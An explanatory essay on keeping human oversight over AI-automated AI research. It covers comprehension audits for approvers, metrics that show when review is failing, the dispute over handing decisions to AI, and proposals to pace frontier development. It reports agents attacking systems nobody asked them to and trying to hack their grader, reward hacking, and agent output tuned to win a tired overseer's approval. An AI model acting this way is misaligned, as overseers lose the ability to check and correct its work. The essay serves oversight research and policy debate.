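The argument for handing over decisions is that human control can lead to deaths. According to Mills, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and others think that if AI is better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in charge. They often make a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The experiments on people and AI deciding together give this some support, since adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better at the task.

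Some researchers want to remove people from AI research. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Lu and others set out an agenda for fully automating research, without human inspections. They also mention Recursive, a start-up that is pursuing recursive self-improvement and uses automated review to detect reward hacking. Lu's group and the start-up both acknowledge that making such systems safe is an open research problem.

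It's hard to say what would demonstrate safety. Self-driving cars make millions of similar journeys, and crashes are difficult to hide, so researchers can compare the cars with human drivers. A model that designs its successor does so only once before the successor takes over. Even a record of ten generations without a disaster would, alone, be compatible with a 26 per cent chance of disaster in each generation (at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). Tests of each model add evidence, but METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

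A record of human approvals may not help much either. Developers can train agents on signals such as whether users approve their work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired overseer may approve any explanation that reads well, and training on her approvals would then produce more fluent explanations and plans that are easier to skim. The approval rate would rise even if the work got no better, and the company might treat the higher rate as a reason to stop asking for her approval.

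### The November 2026 dispute

AI company leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic, but Mills reported that some of its employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Amodei as saying in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives are at stake in a decision. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that belief in a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects one welcomes it.

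Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes handing over governance but has mixed views on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

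The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his distinction, since a machine that drives a car or handles an emergency is doing a task. But his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is much closer to governing than to doing a task, although he added that the distribution could be derived from human values.

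His complaint about slogans is only partly fair, because the products do differ. OpenAI's coding agent normally sends its approval requests to the user, while Anthropic's now sends most of them to another AI model. But either agent could make the faulty filter change without asking anyone.

Amodei's distinction doesn't settle who should approve AI research. Writing software is a task, but if the software trains the next model, it affects every decision people later delegate to that model. Amodei said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself, so he may be closer to his rivals on this question than the argument about free will suggests.

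### How a comprehension audit works

Requiring a person's approval achieves little if she doesn't understand what she is approving. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing her understanding with comprehension audits, which resemble an oral exam for the people responsible for a piece of research.

The auditors first learn how the company's systems work, much as a new engineer would. They then follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases, and select contributions to audit. A contribution is a meaningful piece of work that somebody is accountable for, such as adding a dataset or changing how a model trains. It may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of insufficient review.

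Reviewers study the code, results and decision records without telling the people responsible. When they are ready, they call a meeting, giving too little notice for anyone to learn the subject from scratch. If the meeting doesn't happen within the allowed time, the work goes on hold until it does.

The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors can use software to find and display their work, but they can't use AI to analyse it or produce answers. They also have to disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood at the time. At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a large AI model behaves as it does.

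In the filter example, an auditor might ask what the new code does with a 40-page document. An engineer who had read only the agent's summary wouldn't know that it ignores 39 of the pages. If she had understood the change, she probably would never have approved it.

The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing a lesser gap, while a single critical gap causes a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the auditors verify the fix. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal.

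The pause matters most because it gives managers a reason to allow engineers time to understand their agents' work. A failed audit isn't supposed to affect anyone's performance review. But the audit comes after the work, so a model may already have trained on the leaked test questions by the time anyone asks about the filter.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit. One contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance *d* of finding at least one failure is therefore

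*d* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives the number of audits needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99 per cent chance of finding one, *n* is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so it needs 17. The first three rows below come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last applies the same formula to a lower failure rate:

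| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is modest, but the formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they noticed only half, a true failure rate of 25 per cent would look like 12.5 per cent, and they would need 35 audits. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If one team causes most of them, a random sample could easily contain none of that team's work.

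If all 17 audited contributions pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). And if the company completes 500 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits have only a 3.4 per cent chance of including the one with the filter change. Random audits are a good way to discover that a company's staff have generally lost track of their agents' work, but they are unlikely to catch a particular mistake, so auditors also need the freedom to investigate anything they find suspicious.

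### Objections to the audits

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. The proposal's two worked examples are fictional, and Claude wrote their first drafts. Bodkin and colleagues want a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, with two full-time outside auditors and no binding pauses. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's, not counting the auditors' introduction to its systems.

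That comes to about 52 hours per audit, roughly the time it takes to do a hundred half-hour code reviews. The time is easier to justify because the auditors would spend most of it. The company's engineers would spend far less time on the pilot than on reading more of their agents' code.

The pilot would measure whether two auditors grade the same answers alike, with a target of at least 90 per cent agreement. But Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if almost everyone passed, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were bad at finding gaps. One way to check might be to include some people who had no part in the work they present, without telling the auditors who they are, and see whether the auditors fail them.

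Contributors might also cram for the meeting, though the short notice, follow-up questions and ban on AI answers make this harder. It would be good if the prospect of an audit led people to learn earlier how their agents' code works. But they could also have an agent write a convincing record of decisions that nobody made, which would be a problem because auditors use such records as evidence of what people understood at the time.

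The auditors' independence is a more serious problem. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditor who upsets one of them loses a large part of the market. Even an unpaid auditor may depend on the company for access to its models. Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory audits, with someone other than the company choosing the auditor. This seems essential if a failed audit can delay a release worth billions of dollars.

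Competition creates a similar difficulty, because a company that pauses after a failed audit loses time to rivals that never test their staff, and it may respond by weakening the standard. Bodkin and colleagues propose imposing the same requirement on every competitor by law. They also argue that companies compete on safety, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit outside evaluators. This second answer is weaker, because neither company has agreed to let those evaluators test its staff's understanding.

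### Signs that a check has stopped working

A company can also look in its own records for evidence that a human check is failing. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, and four of them could help reveal such a failure.

The simplest option is a permission list, which shows what a company's AI systems may do with each level of human approval, including none. Comparing this year's list with last year's would show which approvals the company has dropped, but not whether anyone pays attention to the ones that remain.

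Comparing defect rates across levels of review comes closer to measuring that. The company takes a random sample of AI-written work and records who reviewed each item, what faults turned up, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Suppose 1 per cent of unreviewed changes later prove faulty, compared with 0.9 per cent of those a person approved. If the two groups were equally risky before review, the reviewers are catching only about a tenth of the faults.

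The two groups of changes may not be equally risky, since companies tend to send the most dangerous changes to people. Skipping human review for a random selection of low-risk changes would make the comparison fairer. Neither group's figures would include faults that nobody discovers, such as the one in the filter, so the company would still need to plant some faults.

The time researchers spend reviewing AI-generated work is another clue to how closely they check it. Software could measure this time by using AI to classify what is on their screens. If the amount of work doubles and review hours stay the same, each piece gets half as much time on average. But the software can't measure whether a researcher is concentrating on the work, and many people would object to being watched all day.

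The fourth metric is a survey about major decisions, such as launching a training run or deploying a model. Respondents report whether AI supplied the options, provided the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, and what oversight people exercised. A company could add these questions to the form that people already sign. Researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and accepting a good recommendation unchanged is sensible. The answers would therefore be more useful as a trend, especially alongside the defect rates. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if AI's role in major decisions and the number of defects rose together.

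Anthropic and OpenAI already publish related figures, such as how often people intervene in agents' work. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said at what level it would limit automation. Interventions are also ambiguous, because a person can correct an agent after seeing a bad result without understanding the code.

### Making the approver's job possible

Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend give the approver information that doesn't come from the agent's account. She might have to record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. In the filter example, she would write that the filter must catch test questions anywhere in a document, and could then compare the new code with that requirement. Someone could also check the agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions.

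They also want people to do some of the underlying work regularly without AI, so that those people can still judge it. To keep the workload manageable, organisations could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and divide long periods of oversight into shifts. Software can check whatever doesn't need human judgement. Managers should stop rewarding sheer output, and the person who approves a piece of work shouldn't benefit from its approval.

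An organisation can test whether human review is working by planting known errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses one may need a break, different work or more training. The organisation can also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse it in performance reviews. Reviewers might also get good at spotting planted errors in particular.

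Few of these remedies have good evidence behind them for this purpose. Mitchell and colleagues drew most of them from research on other kinds of automation and ran no experiments of their own. Two are new ideas:

- tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise
- checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires

Obvious remedies for errors may not work. In Skitka's flight simulator experiments, neither a reminder to verify nor a second person reduced errors. The case for practising without AI is mostly indirect, since the evidence that pilots' thinking skills fade doesn't show how much practice would preserve them.

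Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. If so, few people will probably turn on optional features that do this.

### Slowing AI research to human speed

Even a well-designed review takes time, so some people want to slow down AI research. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

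Under his plan, companies first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now there is plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

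In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access. The law would also control the overall pace of frontier development and limit how fast AI can improve AI. This limit is the 60-to-90-day wait described earlier, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a shorter version of it. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

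Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project had made a similar proposal in August, *How to Pace the US Frontier*. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it would require a delay before a model may do AI research and cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research.

Neither a delay nor a cap guarantees that people will understand the work. For example, the team of 50 engineers who can properly review 100 of their agents' 800 changes a day would finish a 12-week project with 42,000 changes not properly reviewed. If the agents then stopped and the engineers only reviewed code for eight hours a day, they could review about 8,000 changes during a 14-day wait. A 90-day wait would be long enough to review all 42,000, but only if the company used the time for review instead of producing more code.

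A cap on computing power, by contrast, slows research throughout the project. By Cotra's formula, if AI multiplied labour by nine and computing power for experiments stayed the same, research would go three times as fast. A cap would have to cut that computing power to a ninth to bring research back to human speed, though a looser cap could still prevent further acceleration.

### What slowing down would cost

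Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a long delay could lead to many preventable deaths. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as postponing AI's benefits by a year. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If the company spent the year on work that didn't reduce this risk, the delay would only postpone the benefits.

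A 14-day wait does much less harm to a business. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but investors don't seem to have expected much harm.

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* divides the case for pacing into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third, for example because they expect a less careful company or country to take the lead. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he has a similar worry about authoritarian states.

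### Who would enforce it?

A limit also needs a definition that a company can't easily get around. If a rule bans a new model from doing AI research for 90 days, someone has to decide whether fixing a data filter counts as research, and whether a slightly updated version of an old model is new. Caps on computing power have a similar problem, because some experiments serve both safety and capabilities. Outsiders would need to see how a company divides its computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part of METR's assessment.

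In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit that applied to everyone could help Anthropic stay ahead. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, but not for having no limit. Amodei does want legislation, and he admits that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

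Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's plan, including that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. But he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing to superintelligence to set an example. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

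American AI legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

A national law would not bind companies in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's idea of a coordinated slowdown an extremely complex form of arms control, and quotes the company's view that it would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Scientific American adds that the models' enormous computing infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a data centre exists and how much power it uses, but without access to the company's records,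 they would find it much harder to tell whether the model inside is answering customers' questions or designing its successor.
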